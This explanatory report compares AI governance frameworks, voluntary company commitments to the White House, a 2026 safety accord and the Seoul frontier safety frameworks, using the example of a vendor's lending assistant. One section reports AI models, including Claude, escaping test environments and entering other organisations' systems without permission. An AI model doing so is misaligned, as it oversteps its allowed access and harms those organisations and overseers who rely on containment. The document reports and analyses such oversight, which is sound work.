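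### What to call the vendor

Frameworks also sort the three companies into different roles. The Japanese government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business add another set of names.

| Framework | Model company | Vendor | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI RMF | AI actor in development | AI actor in development and deployment; a "third-party entity" to the bank | AI actor in deployment and operation |
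| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI producer and AI provider | AI producer and AI provider; also the model company's AI customer | AI customer |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Deployer |
| Japan's guidelines | AI developer | AI provider, and perhaps also AI developer because it fine-tunes the model | AI business user |

The word "provider" appears in three of the four rows, with a different meaning in each. In the AI Act, it means a company that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In Japan, it mainly means a company that builds AI into a service for others, and a separate word is used for the company that developed the AI. In ISO/IEC 22989, it means a supplier of a product or service that uses AI, even if the supplier built none of it, so a shop that only resold the assistant could be a provider.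 Under the AI Act, that shop would normally be a distributor.

"Deployment" also differs in meaning between frameworks. NIST's deployment tasks include testing a system with its first users and making it work with a customer's older software, and the vendor may well do this work. In the AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, in this case the bank.

A wrong label mostly causes confusion under the voluntary frameworks, but under the AI Act the label determines the vendor's legal duties. As the provider of a high-risk system, the vendor must run a risk management process, keep technical documentation, write instructions for the bank, and assess whether the system conforms to the Act before selling it. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If the vendor were only a deployer, most of these duties would not apply,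 but it would have to follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system's use, and keep its logs. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

The vendor's role also entitles it to documentation from the company behind any general-purpose model it builds into its own systems. The EU's code of practice includes a standard form for this documentation. In the United States, the vendor would have to negotiate for the same information.

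Rebranding a system can transfer these duties without transferring knowledge of the system. Suppose the bank sells the assistant to smaller lenders under its own brand. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, unless a contract divides the obligations differently. The original vendor is no longer that system's provider, but it must still cooperate and share information. The bank would have to document an assistant that it didn't build and can't repair.

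A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to work out its own roles in ISO's vocabulary, and the auditor doesn't rule on whether the company is a provider under EU law. In July 2026, two European standards bodies published a separate standard on how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the Commission formally recognises that standard, companies that follow it can be presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. CEPA expects companies will probably adopt both standards.

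### How officials make a crosswalk

A crosswalk is supposed to save companies from working out these differences themselves. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists more than a dozen, including two with Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and two with Japan's guidelines. NIST staff check each submission against a few rules, but listing one doesn't mean NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other.

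NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, published in September 2024, shows the method most clearly. The officials took a list of topics from NIST's Playbook and looked up which subcategories of the AI RMF the Playbook links to each one. Japan then identified the parts of its guidelines that address each topic. The officials used the last column to note similarities and differences.

The table has 39 topics, and for 33 of them the last column reads "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means the officials identified no major conceptual differences, though there may still be others. The other six rows are more useful. On decommissioning, for example, NIST emphasises how to shut a system down safely, whereas Japan focuses on what to tell people after the service ends. If the vendor withdrew its assistant, the bank would want both kinds of guidance.

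NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, from April 2024, compares US and Japanese definitions of individual terms. NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". Japan's definition is almost the same, but it says "conditions" instead of "circumstances" and adds that the system should avoid seriously wrong decisions about unrelated events. The same test would be a good start under either definition. The vendor could give the assistant blurred payslips, handwritten ones and payslips in another currency, and measure how much its accuracy falls. If the vendor reports that it tested robustness under the Japanese guidelines, a US bank can assume the word means almost what NIST means by it.

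The officials noted no differences in the "Secure and Resilient" row of *Crosswalk 2*, but five months earlier, in *Crosswalk 1*, they had written that Japan's guidelines contain no clear mention of resilience. In practice, security means keeping thieves out of the loan files, while resilience means that when the model company's service fails, the assistant hands its cases to loan officers instead of producing half-finished recommendations. A vendor could follow the Japanese guidelines on security carefully and have no plan for such a failure, but a bank that read only *Crosswalk 2* would assume that the vendor had one.

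Nothing suggests that anyone meant to hide this. The row combines two terms under one topic, and a match on security was apparently enough to count the whole row as a match. Any crosswalk that matches texts by topic has this weakness, because two texts can set different requirements on the same topic.

NIST also hosts a crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft wrote using the final draft of the standard. Each row gives the full text of a NIST subcategory but only the titles of the matching ISO provisions. In some rows, the provisions match closely. For example, Govern 2.1, on documenting who does what about AI risk, is paired with clause 5.3, on roles, responsibilities and authorities, and one well-made document could probably satisfy both.

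The row for Measure 2.11, the subcategory that covers the bank's test with different names, is more misleading. Microsoft matched it to two items of ISO guidance, one on assessing a system's impact on individuals and groups and the other on assessing its impact on society. A vendor could write such an assessment and discuss discrimination in it without ever running the test. ISO/IEC 42001 has a separate control on verification and validation, which is closer to a test, but this row doesn't include it.

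To get around the problem, a reader needs the full text of the standard, which ISO sells. NIST's rules call for crosswalks to resources that are free to use online, so it is slightly odd that this one is listed. The crosswalk also runs only from NIST's subcategories to ISO's provisions, so anything in the ISO standard with no NIST counterpart would not appear. It also contains small errors. B.2.2 is titled "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another. Crosswalks are useful for finding the relevant passage, but they are weak evidence that work done under one framework counts under the other.

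### What a typical list of risks leaves out

Two companies could use the same definition of risk but start from different lists of what might go wrong. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is the most thorough comparison of such lists. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published classifications. They found 43 of these sources through a systematic search, and experts recommended the other 31. They sorted the risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse, and 24 subdomains.

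The average source covered 8 of the 24 subdomains in the combined list. The narrowest covered one and the broadest 20. Slattery and colleagues also found that sources used the same name for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance. A vendor could do excellent work on preventing leaks without addressing surveillance at all.

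An earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reported how many of its 65 sources covered each subdomain. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of them, but unequal performance across groups appeared in only 17%. A vendor that worked from a typical list would probably check whether the lending assistant treats applicants differently because of their ethnicity. It might not check whether the assistant misreads more payslips from some groups, perhaps because people in those groups tend to work for small employers with unusual forms. Only 32% of sources covered over-reliance, such as loan officers approving whatever the assistant suggests.

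The same percentages give a rough measure of how far two lists agree. If 63% of sources cover a subdomain, the chance that two sources picked at random both cover it is about 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%. Adding up these chances for all 24 subdomains gives the average overlap. If the vendor and the bank each chose a published list at random, they could expect to have only three or four subdomains in common.

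This overstates the problem somewhat. Most of the 74 sources are research papers, and some deal only with language models or with one type of system, so nobody intended them as complete checklists. The search also excluded lists written for a single sector, which a bank would be more likely to use. Slattery and colleagues chose the categories and haven't yet tested whether independent readers would sort the risks the same way.

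The repository doesn't rate how likely or severe each risk is, so a vendor can use it to find gaps in its own list of risks but not to set priorities. Two of its subdomain numbers also differ between sources. The 2026 paper lists cyberattacks and weapons as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page reverses them.

### Terms that are shared and terms that only look shared

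The frameworks agree most closely on terms for technical properties, because NIST copied its definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness from an ISO document, and its definition of validation from ISO's quality vocabulary. INCITS's *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023* likewise describes the AI RMF and two other ISO standards as independent work with some shared foundations in ISO/IEC 22989. A US vendor and a European one can therefore discuss robustness with little risk of misunderstanding. They can also use the same names for the steps in a risk process, as long as neither assumes the other carries them out in the same way.

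Copying a definition makes a term consistent only among the frameworks that copied it. In Japan's guidelines, a system is accurate if it works satisfactorily for its requirements, while NIST defines accuracy by how close results are to the true values. If a bank's contract allows a vendor's assistant to misread 5% of payslips and it misreads 3%, the vendor could call it accurate in the Japanese sense. Under NIST's definition, the bank would still want to know about the 3%, because those readings differ from the true values.

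The terms that frameworks share but define differently are mostly the ones that determine who must do something: "risk", "high-risk", "provider", "deployment" and "accountability". In Japan's guidelines, accountability includes taking legal responsibility for an AI system. *Crosswalk 1* has no separate NIST definition to compare with it. These differences will be hard to remove, because legislators define such words to fit their own laws, and vendors can gain or lose money depending on the definition. Standards bodies could still usefully agree on the remaining technical terms. For the others, the bank is safer if its contract describes the task instead of using the label. For example, the contract could say that the vendor will rerun the name test within ten days of any model update and send the bank the results.

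## Promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI companies have made two sets of promises to the White House, the first under President Biden in 2023 and 2024 and the second under President Trump in September 2026. Public promises should be easier to check than the effects of the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, because named companies make them on a known date. Any organisation can follow the NIST framework or seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and it is hard to tell what either one changed.

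### The eight commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments about generative AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well the 16 companies had kept these commitments. The last column gives the average score for each commitment.

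| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models on purpose to find dangers, from help with weapons to bias | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Protect the numbers that a model learns in training, since anyone who copies them can run the model | 17% |
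| Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Provenance | Mark AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits, their suitable and unsuitable uses, and test results | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Support safety research and safety teams, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
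| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 35% |

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model already released. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best model. Under either wording, the promises did not cover models already on sale in the summer of 2023, so a vendor that built its lending assistant on one could not have relied on them. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

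### How the scoring worked

The White House described the promises in three pages and mostly didn't specify what would count as keeping them. For instance, it didn't say how much red-teaming would be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore took 30 excerpts from the text and wrote a yes-or-no test for each, which they called an indicator. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

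A company got a point if its own public documents, such as model cards, blog posts and security policies, showed that it passed the test. The cut-off was 31 December 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count. Indicators about a particular model applied to the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

One of the 30 indicators concerns who can access a model's weights. The companies had promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To get the point, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to code or data.

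Cohere had stated publicly that only authorised employees whose roles required it could use its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. It got a zero because securing cloud infrastructure isn't the same as securing model weights. Anthropic also got a zero because its safety policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't specifically apply them to weights. Google got the point for limiting access to staff with a business need.

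These decisions are debatable. The recorded reason for Google's point doesn't mention weights either, so the evidence for Google and Cohere looks more similar than their scores of one and zero. Cohere could also object that its weights are probably stored on the cloud infrastructure, so restricting access to the infrastructure would also restrict access to the weights.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people who handed out the same share of points at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is decent but not very high agreement. The whole team then settled the other 117 scores, about seven per company, by discussion. With that many disputed scores, the results are precise enough to distinguish OpenAI (25 points) from Apple (4 points), but not from Anthropic (24 points).

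### What the companies had published

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53% in the full version of the study and 52% in the abstract of the conference version.

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published the results of adversarial tests. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing good practice, a consortium run by NIST. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

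Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The study is inconsistent about Palantir, which it counts among the 11 but gives full marks in the detailed score table. Using the table's score would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero, but the commitment would still rank last.

The 92% average for provenance overstates how well the companies did, because half of them had no flagship model that made images or audio and got the points by default. The eight with such models averaged 84%. Default points account for four of Cohere's 13 points, and leaving out the provenance commitment would lower the overall average from 53% to 47%.

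Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had already found similar results in 2024, when she asked the first seven companies what they had done and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing results.

### Why a zero can mean silence

Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company could have fully kept the other seven and still scored zero on them if it told nobody. This is especially likely for security, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. For example, Google got a zero for detecting insider threats to its Gemini models, but a company of that size probably has a programme to detect them.

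Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators using public documents, so the others could probably reveal more without making theft easier. That seems right and is a good argument for publishing more, but the absence of a public document still isn't evidence that a company's security is lacking.

A point can also overstate what a company did. Meta received one for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect, because the promise to protect children was too vague to support a stricter test.

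The scores are therefore evidence about published documents and only indirect evidence about practice. They are even weaker evidence that the promises changed anything, because Wang and colleagues didn't score companies that hadn't signed or the 16 signatories as they were before signing. Their automated search also went back to the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first promises, so some of the actions that earned points may predate the promises.

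Comparisons among the signatories don't fill this gap. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the two extra months are unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection is slight evidence for this, since it signed in July but scored only 37%, much like the companies that signed later.

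The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership counted as a way of sharing information and could earn a company two points, but that adds only about 7 percentage points. The rest of the gap could come from the forum's influence, or from its members being mostly large developers with more safety staff and more models to write about. The scores are not enough to separate these explanations.

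### The same promises for different jobs

All 16 companies made essentially the same promises, although they do very different work. OpenAI trains its own models, while Palantir and Scale AI mostly build systems, and a promise to guard model weights means little for a company that has few or none. Wang and colleagues object to this uniform treatment, but their scoring only partly corrects for it. Companies with no image or audio models got full marks for provenance by default, but Scale AI got zeros for weight security.

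The vendor of the lending assistant would have had the same difficulty if it had signed. It could have promised to protect the model's weights, but the model company holds those, and none of the eight commitments covers telling a customer when the assistant changes.

The vendor would have benefited more from the scheme by reading other companies' reports. The public reporting commitment covers a model's limits, its suitable uses and its effects on fairness. Cohere's model card, for instance, covers unintended and prohibited uses in decision-making, which anyone planning a tool that recommends loan refusals should read about before choosing the model. But OpenAI, which had the highest total score, did not get the points for reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

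The commitment on information sharing is mostly about contact between developers, or between developers and governments, rather than along the supply chain. Under Wang and colleagues' test, information that companies exchange through a commercial partnership doesn't count. The vendor and the model company have this kind of relationship, so the model company could get full marks without telling the vendor anything.

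Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future promises. Commitments should be precise, with a specific goal and agreement on what evidence would show that a company had reached it. They should target individual companies or one position in the supply chain. The public should also be able to verify them. For example, six months after signing, companies could publish a report on what they did for each commitment and, ideally, what they would have done anyway.

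In September 2024, companies made promises to the White House about sexual images created or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft took on different tasks because they run different platforms. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists its public commitments and what it has done about each. The page is a convenient starting point for outsiders, but Anthropic decides for itself what counts as keeping a promise. Outside assessors may not accept a company's own judgement. Salesforce, for example, credited itself for a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws, but got no point for it because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

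### The accord of September 2026

The second set of promises came after Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures. All three companies had promised in 2023 to red-team their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two that got the point for covering every danger on the White House's list, which included what models do with tools. But the red-teaming promise was about what to test, and these incidents arose from the tests themselves.

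The signatories, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list them in *AISN #83*, were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The document is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

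1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
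4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside assessor added. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. They accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

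Only five of the 16 companies from the first round signed again. xAI is the only new signatory, and no company signed as a deployer. The most important absences are Amazon and Microsoft, which develop models and also sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. If the lending vendor rents its model from one of these clouds, the accord may cover the company that trained the model but not the one that runs it.

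The accord had no dates. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House published a timetable on 3 December 2026 that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force. SpaceX is on the December list in place of xAI, its AI business.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
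| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce which technical safeguards it plans, and by when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

The promises are still voluntary, and the companies have no deadline by which the auditors must finish.

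### The accord against the three recommendations

The December dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments. Whether a company has hired an auditor by January 2027 is a yes-or-no question. But all five items concern only whether something exists or has happened, so a company could meet them all with controls that seldom catch anything. The board meeting is only an aim. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could each meet the same deadline with a different standard.

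The order of the dates is also slightly awkward, because companies hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply. An early start could be useful if the auditor spends January getting to know the company, but it would be a problem if the auditor helped write the standards and later judged whether they were any good.

The accord is better targeted than the earlier promises because it addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and all four layers make sense for such companies. Nvidia is an unusual member because it mainly supplies chips, but it also develops models, and Wang and colleagues scored one of them.

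This narrower focus makes the accord less useful to the bank. In 2023, companies promised to report on limits, suitable uses and fairness, but the dangers Mascellino lists from the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems they shouldn't. If the lending assistant refused more applicants with minority names, the model company could never look for the problem even with all four layers working well. It could choose to monitor for discrimination, but it hasn't promised to.

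The accord is weakest on public verification. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and Mascellino's summary of the four layers includes no duty to publish what they find. Outsiders will probably see the announced plan and may learn the auditor's name, but they won't necessarily learn what the auditor examined, what it found, or what the company did next. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could check whether companies keep their promises only if it could see the audit reports.

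The third layer could still improve on the situation in early 2026 by producing six outside audits, even if each auditor used a different standard.

### Who can audit, and against what

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap because two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She imagines a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favourable report. The firm may be judging controls it helped to design, and customers may read the report as approval of the whole system even if the main risks fell outside the scope.

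Desai has a commercial interest in the answer. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and has certified Anthropic, one of the signatories, under ISO/IEC 42001. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would probably bring her firm business, and strict accreditation could exclude non-profit evaluators that know more about how models behave. But her point about the gap doesn't depend on who makes it, and disclosure rules would also apply to Schellman.

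The choice of auditor matters because quite different checks could be described as an assessment of whether controls work. An auditor from a certification body could check whether the company had assigned duties, kept records and followed its own procedures. A technical evaluator could try to get a model to break out of a test environment and see whether the monitoring caught it. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to judge everything. She points to a new product from the AICPA, the US accountants' association, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

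If a company could afford only one of the two, the technical evaluation would probably be the better choice. In the chemical industry, outside certification of management systems made no detectable difference to emissions or accidents. The incidents of 2026 were also failures of technical containment. Quarterly retests make more sense than a yearly audit when a company may release several models between audits.

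Two of the signatories had already given technical evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

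These arrangements pass several of Desai's tests. METR's staff at Anthropic can see a lot, and they can publish unwelcome findings. The agreed scopes at OpenAI are more concerning, because a serious problem may lie just outside them. Delays could also matter, because a vendor choosing a model in March gets little help from a report published in September, when the developer may have replaced the model.

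Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work inside a bank. The access is comparable, but METR's depends on an agreement with Anthropic, while bank examiners have theirs by law and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, even if it can publish freely. METR's presence at both companies may reduce this problem a little, since it depends less on either of them. METR could also describe the two companies' controls in the same terms, which the accord doesn't require the auditors to do.

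It isn't clear how much the accord contributed to either announcement. Both came after the signing and before the December timetable. The companies may have acted because they had signed, because the summer's incidents had embarrassed them, or because they had been planning to for some time.

### The argument over self-regulation

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

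*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives some of the administration's reasons. Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them, and that developers have already done a great deal of self-policing. He expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who uses a model for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that innovation and safety don't conflict, because companies are also developing technology to make AI safer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

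The argument from complexity is weak. The accord itself calls for outsiders to assess the controls, and within two months Anthropic and OpenAI had both let evaluators in. A more convincing argument is that the government doesn't yet have enough people who can do this work. Relying on law enforcement also leaves out part of the problem, because in the summer's incidents the models got into other people's systems during the developers' own tests, with no criminal user involved.

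The best argument for the accord is that Congress was not about to pass anything stronger. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological progress had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Without the accord, there would probably have been no federal rule at all in autumn 2026, and four layers of control are better than that if companies build them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

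Critics doubt that companies will do enough when they compete hard and other people bear most of the harm. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Duball notes that the companies and the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. If one of the six misses a deadline, it may get bad press, but it doesn't lose a licence or pay a fine.

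A newspaper report from the day of the signing supports the critics. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of the incidents, a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had scored highest for its published documents up to the end of 2024. The score and the incident concern different years, so the incident doesn't refute the score, but good documents weren't enough to make managers act on a warning. The accord's fourth layer could help with this kind of failure, but only if it lets worried staff reach independent directors without their managers deciding what the directors hear.

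The evidence from other industries doesn't fully support Pascal's claim that law is the *only* way, since Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without legal requirements. But the accord has no government inspectors behind it, unlike the voluntary schemes that improved compliance with pollution rules. Lawsuits may partly make up for the lack of inspectors. Plaintiffs have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a company promised an outside audit and then skipped it, plaintiffs might cite the accord against it in court.

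## The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima reports

In 2023, the White House asked every company for nearly the same promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments instead asked each developer to write and publish its own rules for severe risks. In the G7 countries' Hiroshima process, developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. A company's own rules can be more precise than a shared promise, but common questions make companies easier to compare.

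### Who kept the Seoul promise

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most capable models, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If a company couldn't reduce the risk enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

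Four more companies joined later, for a total of 20. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, maintained by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists what the companies published.

| What the company did | Original 16 signatories | Later signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
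| Published a draft by March 2025 and a final version in August | xAI | |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Ten of the original 16 companies published what they had promised, and nine of those had a finished version within about a month of the deadline. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks.

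The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish policies. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies (from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and METR (2025) added nine more the following March. Some of the nine might have been published anyway, because Anthropic had already set an example. But the cluster of new documents around a public deadline is better evidence of an effect than anyone has for the White House promises of 2023.

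The six companies that published nothing faced no obvious consequences beyond appearing on METR's list. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, never signed the commitments.

### What the frameworks contain

A developer starts by choosing which severe risks to cover. The three most common in the 12 frameworks are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each risk, the developer describes the level of capability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, then tests its models against that threshold.

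METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the 12 frameworks include each of the usual parts.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Frameworks that include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | The abilities that would call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How it will stop thieves from copying the model | 11 |
| Safeguards in use | Filters, monitoring or limits on who gets access | 12 |
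| Full-strength testing | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Halting deployment | When it would hold back or withdraw a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building one | 8 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

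Every framework includes the parts that demand least of a company, but several lack conditions for stopping. The Seoul promise covered both development and deployment, but only six frameworks have conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting either.

Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks are also the only two of the 12 in which METR lists discrimination, the risk that most concerns the bank with the lending assistant. Cohere's includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and Nvidia's includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale.

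### Grading the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding assessment that scores the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies. The criteria come from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

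The standard they apply is much stricter than checking whether a part exists. Ideally, a company would first state its risk tolerance, such as the highest probability it will accept of a given number of deaths. It would then pair each measure of danger with a measure of protection. In a hypothetical pair, once a model solves 60% of the tasks in a test of dangerous biology, the company's filters must block 99.9% of harmful requests in adversarial testing. The company would explain why this pair keeps the risk within its tolerance and commit in advance to stopping if the filters fell short.

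A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only said it might do. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
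| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
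| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median overall score is 18%. Scores are low partly because the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, describes industries with decades of practice. It is more useful to compare each framework with what other AI companies already promise. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That figure is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also selects the raters' most generous judgements. Even so, it makes it harder for companies to claim that nobody could promise more.

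Companies did worst on analysis and evaluation, where combining the best provisions from all 12 frameworks would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. Both weaknesses matter because the technology's abilities change every few months. Governance had the largest gap between typical and best practice, with a median score of 20% against 75% for the best provisions combined. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most had no senior executive in charge of risk. Companies could fix this without new science, since banks have long had people in such roles.

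### How far to trust the grades

Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House promises, these grades are based on published documents, so they can miss what companies do but don't publish. Companies also get credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so one could get full credit for setting a threshold so high that nothing would reach it.

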